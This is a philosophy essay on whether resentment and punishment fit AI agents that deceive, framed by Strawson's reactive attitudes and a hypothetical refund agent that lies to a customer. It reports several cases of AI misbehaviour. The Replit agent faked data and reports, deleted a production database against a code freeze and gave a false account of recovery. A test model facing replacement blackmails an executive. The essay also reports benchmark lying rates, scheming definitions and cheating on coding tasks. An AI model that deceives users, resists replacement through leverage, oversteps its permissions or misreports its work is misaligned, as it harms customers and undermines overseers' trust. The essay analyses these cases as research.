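# Blaming and punishing AI systems that deceive: reactive attitudes and the retribution gap

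## When an AI system deceives someone: the case and the basic distinctions

Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, to serve customers and write software. Some of these agents deceive the people they deal with. When harm follows, people get angry and look for someone to blame, and sometimes they direct their anger at the system itself. Whether that makes sense depends on what resentment, blame and punishment presuppose about their target. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to human wrongdoers. Much of the discussion goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that resentment is a response to the ill will or disregard people show one another. In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that autonomous machines will create a "retribution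 gap", in which people want to punish a culprit but nobody deserves punishment.

### Ana's refund

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds and has trained it to keep payouts low. A customer, Ana, asks for 3,000 euros that the company owes her. The agent tells her that it filed her claim and that the company refused it, but it never filed the claim. Its recorded reasoning, the text it writes while working out its next step, shows that it gave this answer to stop her from appealing. Ana does not appeal before the deadline and loses the money.

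The story can be changed in two ways. In the honest-error variant, the agent tries to file the claim, but the form doesn't go through, and the agent mistakenly takes another customer's refusal as the answer to Ana's claim. In the false-record variant, the agent looks up her file, finds an entry reading "filed, refused" that a clerk made by mistake, and passes it on. In both variants, Ana reads the same message and loses the same sum as in the original story.

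Only the original story contains deception, which is causing someone to hold a false belief where producing that belief serves the deceiver's goal. A similar definition is common in AI research. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, defines deception as inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. A benefit that is only a side effect doesn't count as serving the deceiver's goal. Ana's false belief saves the company 3,000 euros in the variants too, but only in the original story does the saving explain why the agent sent the message. In the variants, the agent would have sent the same message even if an appeal had cost the company nothing.

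The definition does not require a lie. The agent could have deceived Ana by truthfully saying that few appeals succeed while leaving out that it had filed nothing. The definition also does not require the agent to have feelings, understand right and wrong, or wish to hurt her. If the clerk had deliberately falsified the entry to get rid of Ana, the false-record variant would contain deception, but the clerk would be the one deceiving her, using the agent as a means.

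Scheming is a narrower kind of deception, in which an AI system hides goals of its own from the people who train, run or use it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence, and so looks to outsiders both law-abiding and unusually good at the job. Ana's agent does not clearly fit this definition. It hides a good deal from Ana, but its goal of low payouts came from the company. It would be scheming if, for example, it had come to pursue low payouts for their own sake and falsified its reports to the company's auditors to protect that goal.

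*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the developer or the deploying company intends or has an interest in. If the company forbids lying to customers, Ana's agent comes closer to scheming in this sense, but her loss is the same whether or not we call it scheming.

### The Replit incident

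The best-known real case of this kind began in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) traces Lemkin's posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he wrote that it "was lying and being deceptive all day". He said it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on a piece of code.

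Then the agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had run commands without permission and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him, falsely, that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

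The wrong answer about the rollback may not have been deception. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made the answer up or not known about the recovery options, and the second possibility would make it an honest error, like the one in that variant of Ana's case. It is also hard to see what the agent stood to gain from that answer. The fake data and reports are stronger candidates for deception, because hiding a bug makes unfinished work pass for finished work. But the evidence for them is Lemkin's posts, which record what the agent did and wrote, so we have to infer its reasons. In Ana's case, we stipulated that the log shows the reason.

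Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, was less hesitant. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he called the Replit case perhaps less than scheming "but definitely deception". However, he recalled the agent denying the deletion, whereas in the reports from July it confessed.

Lemkin's reaction was mixed. He wrote that if Replit had deleted his database there would be "hell to pay", without saying whether he would hold the product or the company responsible. He also wrote that he understood Replit to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but immediately complained that it "ignores all orders", as one might complain about a subordinate. By 19 July he was using it again, with less enthusiasm. On 20 July the agent broke another freeze, and he concluded that nobody could enforce one in such a product. He later told Fortune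 that all AIs "lie", that this was "as much a feature as a bug", and that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

The company responded like the maker of a faulty product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced a separation between development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode for planning with the agent without exposing code to it. NDTV reported that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

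### Evidence beyond one incident

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* presents KnownLieBench, a benchmark that puts language models in the position of Ana's agent and is meant to separate lying from not knowing. The researchers first give the model the company's policy and a customer's record and ask a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. The same model then serves a simulated customer under a private business objective that favours denying the claim, but with no instruction to lie. This conversation counts only if the model answered the neutral question correctly. The researchers also run control conversations without the conflicting incentive to measure how often the model makes false claims anyway.

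Across eighteen models and eight kinds of customer service, including airline refunds and health insurance, the agents lied in about a quarter of the conversations included in the count. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 never lied under the incentive and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. When the researchers explicitly ordered the models to deny the claim and invent a reason, the average rate of lying rose to around 69 percent. The agents commonly lied by making up a company policy.

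Among the eleven models that lied most under the incentive, lies succeeded about 18 percent of the time against customers who started out suspicious and about 58 percent of the time against those who started out trusting. The customers were programs, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a real person in Ana's position would be deceived. A model's correct answer to the neutral question shows that it could work out what the company owed, but not what it was representing when it wrote the false sentence.

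A smaller case like Ana's occurred in a simulated vending-machine business. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then skipped the payment on the grounds that "every dollar matters". The model deceived the customer if it was never going to pay, but it broke a promise if it was going to pay when it agreed and dropped the plan later.

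Figures from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving, and counted 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They instructed the language model that scored the posts to assume a mundane error in doubtful cases. Still, 516 of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, and the total includes open disobedience as well as concealment, so it is not a count of schemes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2 percent of them. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 statement that the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task. Ana's agent did this when it reported filing a claim it had never filed.

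By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, not all of them deceptive (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune, 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described an agent that falsely denied its actions to a user.

### Responsibility, blame and fittingness

Suppose, then, that Ana finds out. "Who is responsible?" is the natural thing to ask, and it runs several questions together. Danaher, drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Nicole Vincent, separates three relations that the word can name:

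- Causal responsibility is a causal link between an agent, what it did and some outcome. Ana's agent has it in all three versions of the story, because its message is what kept her from appealing.
- Moral responsibility exists when the link makes the agent an appropriate subject of blame, which usually depends on whether it had the right capacities and exercised them at the time. Whether Ana's agent has any such responsibility, even in the original story, is the disputed point.
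- Liability is what someone must bear as a result. It may be compensatory, which means paying back the victim, or punitive, which means suffering harm and public condemnation. The company could owe Ana her 3,000 euros even if nobody deserves to suffer for what happened.

When a human causes harm, the three usually occur together. In Danaher's example, a drunk driver injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, pays compensation and goes to prison. When an autonomous machine causes harm, one may be present without the others. The law can already make someone pay without proof of fault, for example through strict liability, so Ana might get her money back without the question of blame being settled.

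Blaming is something people do or feel, but whether someone is blameworthy does not depend on how others respond. An undiscovered thief is blameworthy though nobody blames the thief, and a crowd can blame an innocent bystander. Punishment is harsh treatment that expresses condemnation and is imposed on a supposed wrongdoer for a wrong. So Ana may blame the agent as soon as she reads its log, but her anger does not make it blameworthy. And if the company retrains the agent merely to prevent further losses, it is not punishing the agent.

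The last distinction is between whether Ana's anger is fitting and whether it is useful. A response is fitting when it is correct about its object, as fear is when its object is dangerous. Someone offered a large sum to fear a harmless spider has an excellent reason to want the fear, but the fear would not be fitting, because the spider is still harmless. A response can also be fitting but very unwise to show, as a hostage's resentment of an armed captor may be. If furious messages to the refund agent got Ana her money sooner, her fury would be useful, but it would still be an open question whether the agent is the kind of thing that fury can be correct about.

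## Strawson's account of resentment and its suspension

To know whether anger at an AI agent can be correct, we need to know what this kind of anger is about. Strawson (1962) gave his answer in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture to the British Academy. He was trying to settle a dispute over determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people choose. "Pessimists" held that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame or punishment. "Optimists" replied that blame and punishment would still be useful for regulating behaviour. Strawson thought the optimists had left out something vital and the pessimists were wrong to look for it in metaphysics. He looked for it in how people feel towards those who help or hurt them.

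### The demand for goodwill

In Strawson's example, someone treads on another person's hand. An accident may hurt as much as an act of contempt or malice, but normally only the latter provokes real resentment. Likewise, people are grateful to someone who meant to help them, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit them. Sometimes the injury lies almost entirely in the attitude, as with a deliberate insult.

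Resentment is therefore a response to quality of will, the regard, disregard or malice that an act expresses. People demand some degree of goodwill from those they deal with, though how much is enough depends on whether the other person is a lover, a colleague or a stranger in a shop. For Strawson, making this demand just is being prone to attitudes like resentment when someone disregards it. The deception gives Ana something to resent that an honest mistake would not, provided that the deceiver is a suitable target.

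Forgiveness fits the same pattern. Asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly disowning that attitude for the future. Forgiving someone means accepting this and giving up the resentment.

Strawson distinguishes the wronged person's own attitudes from those people feel on another's behalf and those they direct at themselves. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* covers all three with one formula: a reactive attitude is x's reaction to what x takes to be the quality of y's will towards z. The reaction may be resentment or gratitude if x and z are the same person, indignation or moral admiration if x, y and z are three different people, and guilt or remorse if x and y are the same person. Frustration and disappointment don't fit the formula, because someone can feel them about the weather.

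Resentment, guilt and indignation normally come together. Strawson imagines a person who resents every slight and feels guilty about hurting others, but is never indignant on anyone else's behalf. Such a "moral solipsist" would believe that he and everyone else owe each other regard, but that other people don't owe it to one another. Strawson doubts that anyone could be like this.

Strawson also connects these attitudes to punishment. Someone who is indignant withdraws some goodwill from the offender and becomes more willing to see the offender suffer. An offender who feels guilty becomes more willing to accept punishment as due. Strawson insists that people who partially withdraw their goodwill in this way still see the offender as a member of the moral community, though one who has violated its demands.

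### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson sorts the many reasons people withdraw resentment into two groups, which later writers call excuses and exemptions.

Excuses such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative" concern the act, and give no reason to stop seeing the person as someone who can be resented. If someone treads on another person's hand because he lost his balance, the injury is compatible with his having had all the goodwill that could be asked of him. The demand for goodwill still applied to him, and he met it. If he treads on the hand again tomorrow out of spite, resentment will be appropriate.

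Exemptions concern the agent. Some are temporary, such as "he wasn't himself" or "he was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion". Strawson cares more about the lasting ones, such as "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic". The circumstances may be normal and the act may look hostile, but people who accept the exemption stop making the ordinary demand for goodwill of this agent, for a time or altogether.

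In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), Gary Watson distinguishes reasons not to feel resentment from things that merely prevent it. Someone jostled in a crowd may feel no resentment because he is tired, frightened or hardened to city life, but these are only causes. If he learns that the person who bumped into him had been pushed, he has a reason not to feel resentment, because the bump did not show disregard for him.

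Exemption also comes in degrees. Strawson describes parents as moving gradually from managing a young child to holding the child to account. They scold and praise before the child can fully understand, and these rehearsals become real blame and praise as the child matures. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient, but the treatment is supposed to make the suspension unnecessary.

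### The objective attitude

When people accept a lasting exemption, they tend to take up what Strawson calls the objective attitude. They see the other person as someone to manage, treat, cure, train or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and the love that two adults feel for each other. Strawson says that one can fight or negotiate with a person seen in this way, but not quarrel or reason with him.

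People can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults. Someone worn out by a difficult relative may start thinking about how the relative "works", an official may think about people this way when planning a policy, and others may do so out of curiosity. But Strawson thinks nobody can normally keep this up for long. If a relationship stays strained, people have to do something else, such as ending it.

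Strawson's answer to the pessimists rests on this account. Determinism would give people a reason to drop resentment only if it made them see everyone objectively all the time. It does not imply that every injury is an accident, so it does not excuse every injury. Nor can it make everyone abnormal, since abnormality cannot be universal. And when people exempt someone, they never do so because they think determinism holds in that one case. The only remaining possibility is that a theoretical conviction might lead people to give up the reactive attitudes entirely. Strawson grants that this is not self-contradictory, but he finds it "practically inconceivable" for human beings as they are, because they are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships and a life without those relationships would be one of isolation.

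Someone may object that the question is whether it would be rational to give up attitudes such as resentment if determinism were true, whether or not people are capable of it. Strawson answers that anyone who raises this objection has failed to grasp how deeply people are committed to these attitudes. He adds that if people could choose whether to keep them, they could choose rationally only by weighing what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would have no bearing on whether the choice was rational.

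Scholars disagree about how this argument works. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common interpretations. On one, Strawson is making the psychological claim that people cannot drop these attitudes, much as they cannot remember everything they hear. On the other, he is making the conceptual point that nobody can justify or criticise a whole practice using notions that the practice itself constitutes. Hieronymi argues that neither interpretation would lead a reader to expect Strawson to charge his opponent with missing the point, as he does twice in the text.

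On any of these interpretations, the argument is about giving up the attitudes towards everyone. It allows a lasting objective attitude towards particular individuals, which Strawson thought was the only civilised attitude available towards the severely deranged. So it cannot show that people must extend resentment to any new kind of agent.

### Two readings of Strawson

If resentment towards a two-year-old is out of place, what makes it so? Readers of Strawson disagree.

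On Watson's practice-first reading of Strawson, being responsible just is being an appropriate target of the reactive attitudes, and there is no deeper fact that the attitudes have to match. We understand what responsibility is only through the practice of holding people responsible, whereas philosophers had traditionally thought that people first judge someone responsible and then feel resentment as a result. Fabio Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, likewise takes Strawson to look for the grounds of responsibility in actual practices and not in conditions outside them. There is good evidence for this reading in the lecture, where Strawson says that the general framework of attitudes comes with human society and neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. He compares it to the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people did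 not choose and could not give up.

On a facts-first reading, whether a reactive attitude is appropriate depends on independent facts about the agent, so resentment can be mistaken in the way that fear of a harmless spider is. The text also supports this reading, because Strawson explains exemptions by pointing to incapacities. His examples include a person whose picture of reality is pure fantasy, a person with no moral sense, and a child who is not yet "truly capable" of holding or being the object of the full range of moral attitudes. Whether someone has such an incapacity does not seem to depend on how others feel.

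Some uses of Strawson fit either reading. *Once More to the Limits of Evil*, an article in The Journal of Ethics, proposes to discover the conditions of responsibility by studying when resentment, indignation and guilt are fitting. A facts-first reader will take this as a way to learn about agents, while a practice-first reader will take it as a way to make the rules of the practice explicit. Victoria McGeer (2014) departs from the usual picture altogether and argues that Strawson's defence of responsibility is partly consequentialist, meaning that it rests partly on the good that the practice does. Although Strawson criticises the optimists, he ends by saying that their view is right once radically modified.

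The two readings differ most over the word "appropriate". The practice-first reader doesn't have to take it to mean only "what most people feel", and can say that a crowd is wrong to blame an innocent bystander. Strawson allows endless room for criticism within the practice, and by the practice's own standards it matters whether the bystander did anything. The remaining dispute is whether people could have had a different practice, with different exemptions, without getting anything wrong.

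Which reading is right matters a great deal for new kinds of agent. Suppose that over a few generations people come to resent, forgive and accept apologies from a kind of being that everyone now exempts. On the practice-first reading, those beings would be responsible once this practice was a settled part of human life, and it would make no sense to ask whether they really were. On the facts-first reading, everyone could be wrong to hold them responsible, and people today could be wrong to exempt them. Strawson knew that the practice changes. He warned that his descriptions partly reflected the culture of his time, and he wrote that indignation is felt on behalf of all human beings "as we now think".

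Disability theorists have raised a related worry. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses Jules Holroyd's argument that Strawson's "conventionalism" is poorly suited to accommodate the standpoints of neurodivergent disabled people, many of whom would fall under his labels "insane" and "mentally disordered". If the practice of holding people responsible defines who is responsible, those it wrongly excludes have little outside that practice to appeal to.

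The lecture seems to support an intermediate position. Human concerns explain why certain capacities matter for resentment, but resenting an infant does not give it those capacities. Strawson's remarks on upbringing complicate this slightly, because years of being held to account help a child acquire them. Even so, the later resentment is appropriate because of the child's growing capacities.

### Wallace on holding someone to a demand

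Strawson's reactive attitudes are a loose family that includes love and hurt feelings. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*, R. Jay Wallace (1994) concentrates on resentment, indignation and guilt, and analyses them in terms of demands. He describes the negative reactive emotions as "focused emotional responses to the violation of moral obligations that we accept" (quoted in Coleen Macnamara, *Taking Demands Out of Blame*).

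A commuter who expects the train at 8.15 is making a prediction, and she may be annoyed if it is late. A woman who expects her brother to repay a loan may be holding him to it without any confidence that he will. For Wallace, holding someone to a demand means being disposed to feel an emotion such as resentment if they violate it, and blaming them means feeling that emotion because of what they have done. The sister therefore holds her brother accountable even while she is calm and he has not defaulted.

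Wallace explains exemptions differently, because his main question is when it is fair to hold people responsible. An exemption would then mean that it is unfair to hold this agent to the demand, even if the agent's behaviour was as hostile as it looked. Fairness is a moral standard, so we cannot settle that question just by observing whom people resent.

Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, adds that the demands behind resentment are directed, meaning that one person owes something to another. He rejects the old idea that this kind of anger necessarily includes a wish to harm its target. It does create friction by disposing the wronged person to protest and call the wrongdoer to account, and if things go well it leads to an apology and amends. Wallace contrasts this with a boss who hurls plates at the wall and screams at subordinates over trouble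 the boss has caused. The subordinates have violated no demand, so they have nothing to acknowledge or put right.

### Watson on moral address

Watson points out that Strawson's account doesn't explain why the ill will of exempt agents isn't enough to warrant resentment. If resentment is a response to ill will, excuses work because they show that there was no ill will. But exempt agents often do show ill will. For example, a child can be spiteful, and a psychotic person can be hostile.

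Watson answers that resentment both registers ill will and addresses a demand to its target. *Praise as Moral Address* (Telech 2021) quotes his descriptions of reactive attitudes as "incipient forms of communication" or "forms of moral address". A demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. Very young children have no clear idea that other people are as real as themselves. Later they understand that hitting hurts but not that words can, and later still they may lack the concept of reasonable regard. Resentment towards them therefore fails as a demand.

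Watson claims that the most direct expression of resentment would be a complaint and a demand addressed to the wrongdoer, even though people very often keep their resentment to themselves. This claim is not about usefulness, and he notes that showing resentment to a child often has good effects.

Watson tries to extend the idea to people under great strain. Someone who has just lost his job and snaps at a friend fully understands the friend's complaint, but the rudeness doesn't reflect his moral self, which would also reject it. Watson admits that this is sketchy. Behaviour under stress might reveal what a person's moral self is like under stress. Guilt raises another difficulty, because a demand seems to need two parties, and a guilty person addresses only himself.

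The hardest case in the essay is the real case of Robert Harris. In July 1978, Harris, aged 25, and his younger brother Daniel wanted a car for a bank robbery in California. Harris forced his way at gunpoint into a car where two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, were eating lunch. He promised that nobody would hurt them, then shot them both dead as they walked away. Daniel recalled Harris laughing. About fifteen minutes after the killings, Harris ate the boys' leftover hamburgers. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution, which took place in April 1992 (*Passion's Posse Claims a Victim*, Los Angeles Times commentary, 1992).

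Harris seems clearly blameworthy, but he creates a problem for the idea that blame is a form of moral address. The philosopher Lawrence Stern, whom Watson discusses, held that people who morally disapprove of someone normally believe that he shares their principles or could come to share them. Harris apparently could not come to share them. If resentment is an invitation to dialogue, then resenting him would be misplaced, and extreme evil would exempt a person from blame.

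Watson avoids this result by separating understanding from acceptance. Harris understood what others demanded of him and rejected it. His refusal to talk was a way of repudiating the moral community, and it makes people more indignant. So the target of resentment must be able to understand the demand, but need not share the values behind it or be open to persuasion. Resentment towards someone like Harris becomes a denunciation without hope of an adequate reply. Watson's condition is easier to meet than Stern's, though he concedes that what moral understanding involves is a complex question.

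Then Watson turns to Harris's childhood. His mother gave birth to him prematurely, hours after her husband had struck her in the stomach. His father beat him, and his mother came to hate him and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. As a boy he cried at the film *Bambi*. As a teenager he went to a federal youth prison, where, according to his sister, he was raped several times and twice cut his wrists.

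Learning about Harris's childhood changes most people's reactions to him, even though it doesn't show that he wasn't cruel or that he failed to understand what he was doing. Watson thinks they remain indignant but become ambivalent, because they now see him as both a victim and someone who victimized others. They may also suspect that they would have turned out no better after such a childhood, which makes it harder to blame him from a position of superiority.

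The condition that a target must understand the demand does not explain this change, since Harris's understanding is the same before and after we hear his story. Determinism doesn't explain it well either. As Watson puts it, we think it is no wonder Harris became what he was, which is weaker than thinking that he had to. If responsibility depends on whether an agent can understand a demand now, the agent's history should matter only as evidence of that ability. Harris's history seems to matter in its own right, and Watson concludes that holding people responsible is philosophically less innocent than Strawson supposed.

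## Whether resentment towards a deceiving AI system is fitting

Strawson's standard examples of people whom it is out of place to resent are very young children and the severely deranged. Several philosophers think AI systems belong with them. Their reasoning, which we can call the exemption argument, runs as follows:

1. Resentment is fitting only towards something that can understand a moral demand and answer it.
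2. Present AI systems cannot do this.
3. So resentment towards them is unfitting, however natural it may be.

The requirement in the first line comes from Watson's idea that resentment addresses a demand to its target. The argument does not depend on how many people get angry at AI systems. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, point out that if most people started holding young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that young children were responsible. Accepting the argument would not make anyone's anger disappear either, and Ana could agree with every step and still be furious with the refund agent.

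Tollon defends the conclusion in most detail. He borrows from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who divides responsibility into three kinds, each with its own emotions:

- Attributability concerns character, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain. An act has to express what the agent cares about, which is why a considerate partner who snaps during a stressful week at work doesn't deserve disdain. Tollon holds that AI systems care about nothing, and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.
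- Answerability concerns judgement, and the matching emotions are pride and regret. An answerable agent can justify what it did. Tollon thinks an AI system can at most supply a technical explanation of how its output came about, which is not a justification.
- Accountability concerns regard for others, and the matching emotions are resentment and indignation, which Tollon groups together as "agential anger". He holds that AI systems can neither weigh other people's interests nor take up the point of view of someone they have harmed.

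He concludes that the objective attitude is right in all three cases. His example is a phone that reports an error just as he is ordering running shoes. It makes sense for him to be angry that he missed the shoes, because the phone frustrated his goal. But agential anger also moves people to take revenge, which is absurd when the target is a phone.

Ana's agent is less like a phone than Tollon's argument requires. It wrote down a reason for misleading her before it acted. If she asked it to defend its answer, it could produce something with the form of a justification, perhaps about the company's duty to control costs. Tollon could reply that the words express no judgement, but he would now have to argue for this, as he didn't in 2022 when he was writing about self-driving cars and Netflix recommendations. His point about borrowed values is also incomplete. People get many of their values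 from their parents, and few people think this alone stops the values from being theirs. He would have to show that an AI system cannot make a value its own.

### Psychopaths and moral understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether resentment needs a target with moral understanding, even when the target is human. Their usual test case is the psychopath, described as someone who reasons well about how to get things and knows that other people forbid certain acts, but doesn't care. Litton's *Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two views of such a person. One holds that a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for responsibility. The other also requires the capacity to grasp distinctly moral reasons and to control oneself in light of them. The same disagreement arises over an AI agent that plans competently.

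Matthew Talbert has defended the blameworthiness of psychopaths since *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008). He concedes that a psychopath may be unable to think that a victim's moral standing counts for nothing, because that thought uses a concept the psychopath lacks. But the psychopath can still judge that the victim's pain is no reason to stop. Talbert thinks this judgement shows enough disregard to warrant resentment.

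Dana Nelkin objects that people who cannot recognise moral considerations cannot disregard them either, so what looks like cruelty in a psychopath isn't really cruelty. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), Talbert answers that even if "cruelty" is the wrong word, what psychopaths do can matter to other people in a way that makes blame appropriate. He adds that if nobody can disregard a consideration without recognising it, then blame requires actual moral understanding and not just the capacity for it, which is more than Nelkin wants to require. Such a requirement would excuse a callous person who could have seen what was wrong but never thought about it.

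Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues instead that psychopaths do not deserve full blame even if they know what morality requires, because of how they come to know it. In his view, someone who has learned that hurting people is forbidden but does not appreciate what it is to be hurt does something less bad by breaking that rule than an ordinary person would. If Levy is right, the point applies at least as strongly to a language model, which learned its moral rules from text.

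There is also a middle position. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* treats psychopaths as clearly responsible in the attributability sense, because their acts reflect stable vices, but treats their accountability as a harder question. Tollon agrees that people can look down on psychopaths and demand reasons from them, although resenting them may not be fitting. He exempts AI systems from all three kinds of responsibility, and so ranks them below psychopaths.

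If Talbert is right, the exemption argument sets too high a standard for being a fitting target of resentment. But his view alone does not show that AI systems are blameworthy, because it requires the agent to have judged that Ana's loss was no reason against deceiving her. Whether a line of recorded reasoning amounts to such a judgement is part of the question of whether machines can have ill will.

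The comparison with psychopaths also has limits. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, reports that philosophers have exempted them for lacking moral understanding, moral rationality, personhood, or the capacity for fully fledged reactive attitudes. An AI system could do well on one of these and lack another entirely. Psychopaths also want things for themselves and can be hurt, and it is unclear whether either is true of the refund agent.

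### What moral talk shows

Present models readily discuss, apply and argue about moral reasons. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help design mobile game features that would increase engagement among young, low-income players who were already spending heavily on the game's chance-based mechanics. Without being told what was wrong with the request, the model noted in its reasoning that this would exploit gambling tendencies in vulnerable people who could less afford the losses, and it refused.

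This is good evidence against the view that AI systems cannot handle moral concepts at all. Also, if Ana's agent can explain when asked why it is wrong to tell customers that a claim was filed when it wasn't, the company can hardly plead that the agent had no access to the rule. But an agent can state a rule that had no influence on what it did.

Sofroniew and colleagues provide evidence of such a separation. They found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to emotion concepts and made them stronger or weaker, a technique called steering. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model usually voiced some ethical concern even when it went on to blackmail him. When the researchers weakened the pattern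 for nervousness, it blackmailed him more often and showed few reservations. In one transcript, it called the blackmail "ethically justified", partly on the grounds that preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value. The model used moral language whether or not it hesitated, and the language didn't prevent the blackmail in either case.

A model's text can also leave out part of what drives its behavior. The researchers gave the model programming tasks it could not complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made it more likely to cheat, but one such transcript showed no clear sign of desperation.

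When a human swindler speaks beautifully about honesty, we take it as proof that the swindler understands what honesty is, though not as proof of sincerity. People learn such words while being hurt, scolded and forgiven, and it is hard to see how someone could master them without understanding them. A language model, however, might use them fluently without understanding them, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people hurt, scold and forgive one another.

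In *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, Smith and Vickers (2021) propose crediting an AI system with a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour, a strict rule they take from research on octopuses. By this rule, moral talk alone will probably never be enough to credit a system with such a capacity, because training on human writing will always be another possible explanation. The rule may be too strict, since a model that correctly applies a principle to a case unlike anything in its training has done more than repeat what people wrote, though it is hard to tell how much more from the conversation alone.

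A deceiver may also apologize well only to placate its victim. Suppose Ana confronts the agent, and it admits what it did, explains why this was wrong and says it is sorry. She can't tell from the apology alone whether the agent is sincere or trying to prevent a complaint. Replit's agent confessed to a "catastrophic failure" after deleting Lemkin's database, and within days it broke another code freeze.

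Later conduct is better evidence, such as whether the agent corrects Ana's file without being told to, and whether it tells the next customer the truth when a lie would save money and nobody is checking. If the agent keeps no memory of Ana and nobody retrains it, her complaint will have no effect on how it treats the next customer. Even if its conduct improves, that might only be because the company changed its instructions.

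The argument for exempting AI systems from resentment seems stronger when it relies on their inability to answer a demand than when it relies on their inability to understand one. Watson could treat Robert Harris's refusal to talk as a rejection of the demand because Harris understood it. But an agent that apologises to Ana and then deceives the next customer in the same way has not clearly rejected anything, because its apology may have no connection to what it does later. This depends on how the particular system works, and an agent that remembered complaints and changed its behaviour because of them would be harder to exempt.

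### Whether the target needs emotions

Smith and Vickers would require more than this. They start from what Hieronymi calls statistically ordinary capacities, those that members of the existing moral community normally have. People's expectations of one another depend on these capacities, and people exempt those who lack them. Smith and Vickers think a member of the moral community must be able to have reactive attitudes, to see other people's reactive attitudes as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them. An AI system is responsible if it really has these capacities and people are disposed to react to it as they do to one another. The disposition alone isn't enough, since sincerely resenting a coffee table after banging a knee on it doesn't make the table responsible.

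They then distinguish two kinds of AI. "Weak AI" may behave exactly like a person but has no inner life or will, so it can only seem to show ill will and is never responsible. "Strong AI" behaves like a person and also has an inner life. If that inner life includes the emotions that reactive attitudes require, they see no reason to exempt it, because being made of code is not a morally important difference. In 2021 they thought such systems were a long way off.

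They consider the objection that weak AI might become so common that its capacities would count as ordinary. They reply that it would still be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder even if 55 percent of the world's population were three years old or younger.

Their verdict on weak AI follows almost directly from the definition. Ana can learn from it what she would have to find out about the agent, but not what she would find. The emotional requirement is more open to dispute. Smith and Vickers discuss Deborah Tollefsen's argument that people can rightly blame a tobacco company as a whole, and not only its executives, for lying about cigarettes, because a company can deliberate as a group and take moral considerations into account. Some philosophers think groups have emotions of their own. Anyone who doubts this but still thinks it fitting to resent a tobacco company has to give up the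 requirement, at least for groups.

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that functionally sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they were not conscious. This counts against the view that reactive attitudes require an inner life, but it doesn't show that resentment would be appropriate too. People love infants, who cannot understand a complaint, whereas resentment seems to require a target that can.

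If the requirement stands, the work of Sofroniew and colleagues is directly relevant. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt it, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a characteristic pattern, or "vector", for each one. The list included "guilty", "indignant", "remorseful" and "resentful".

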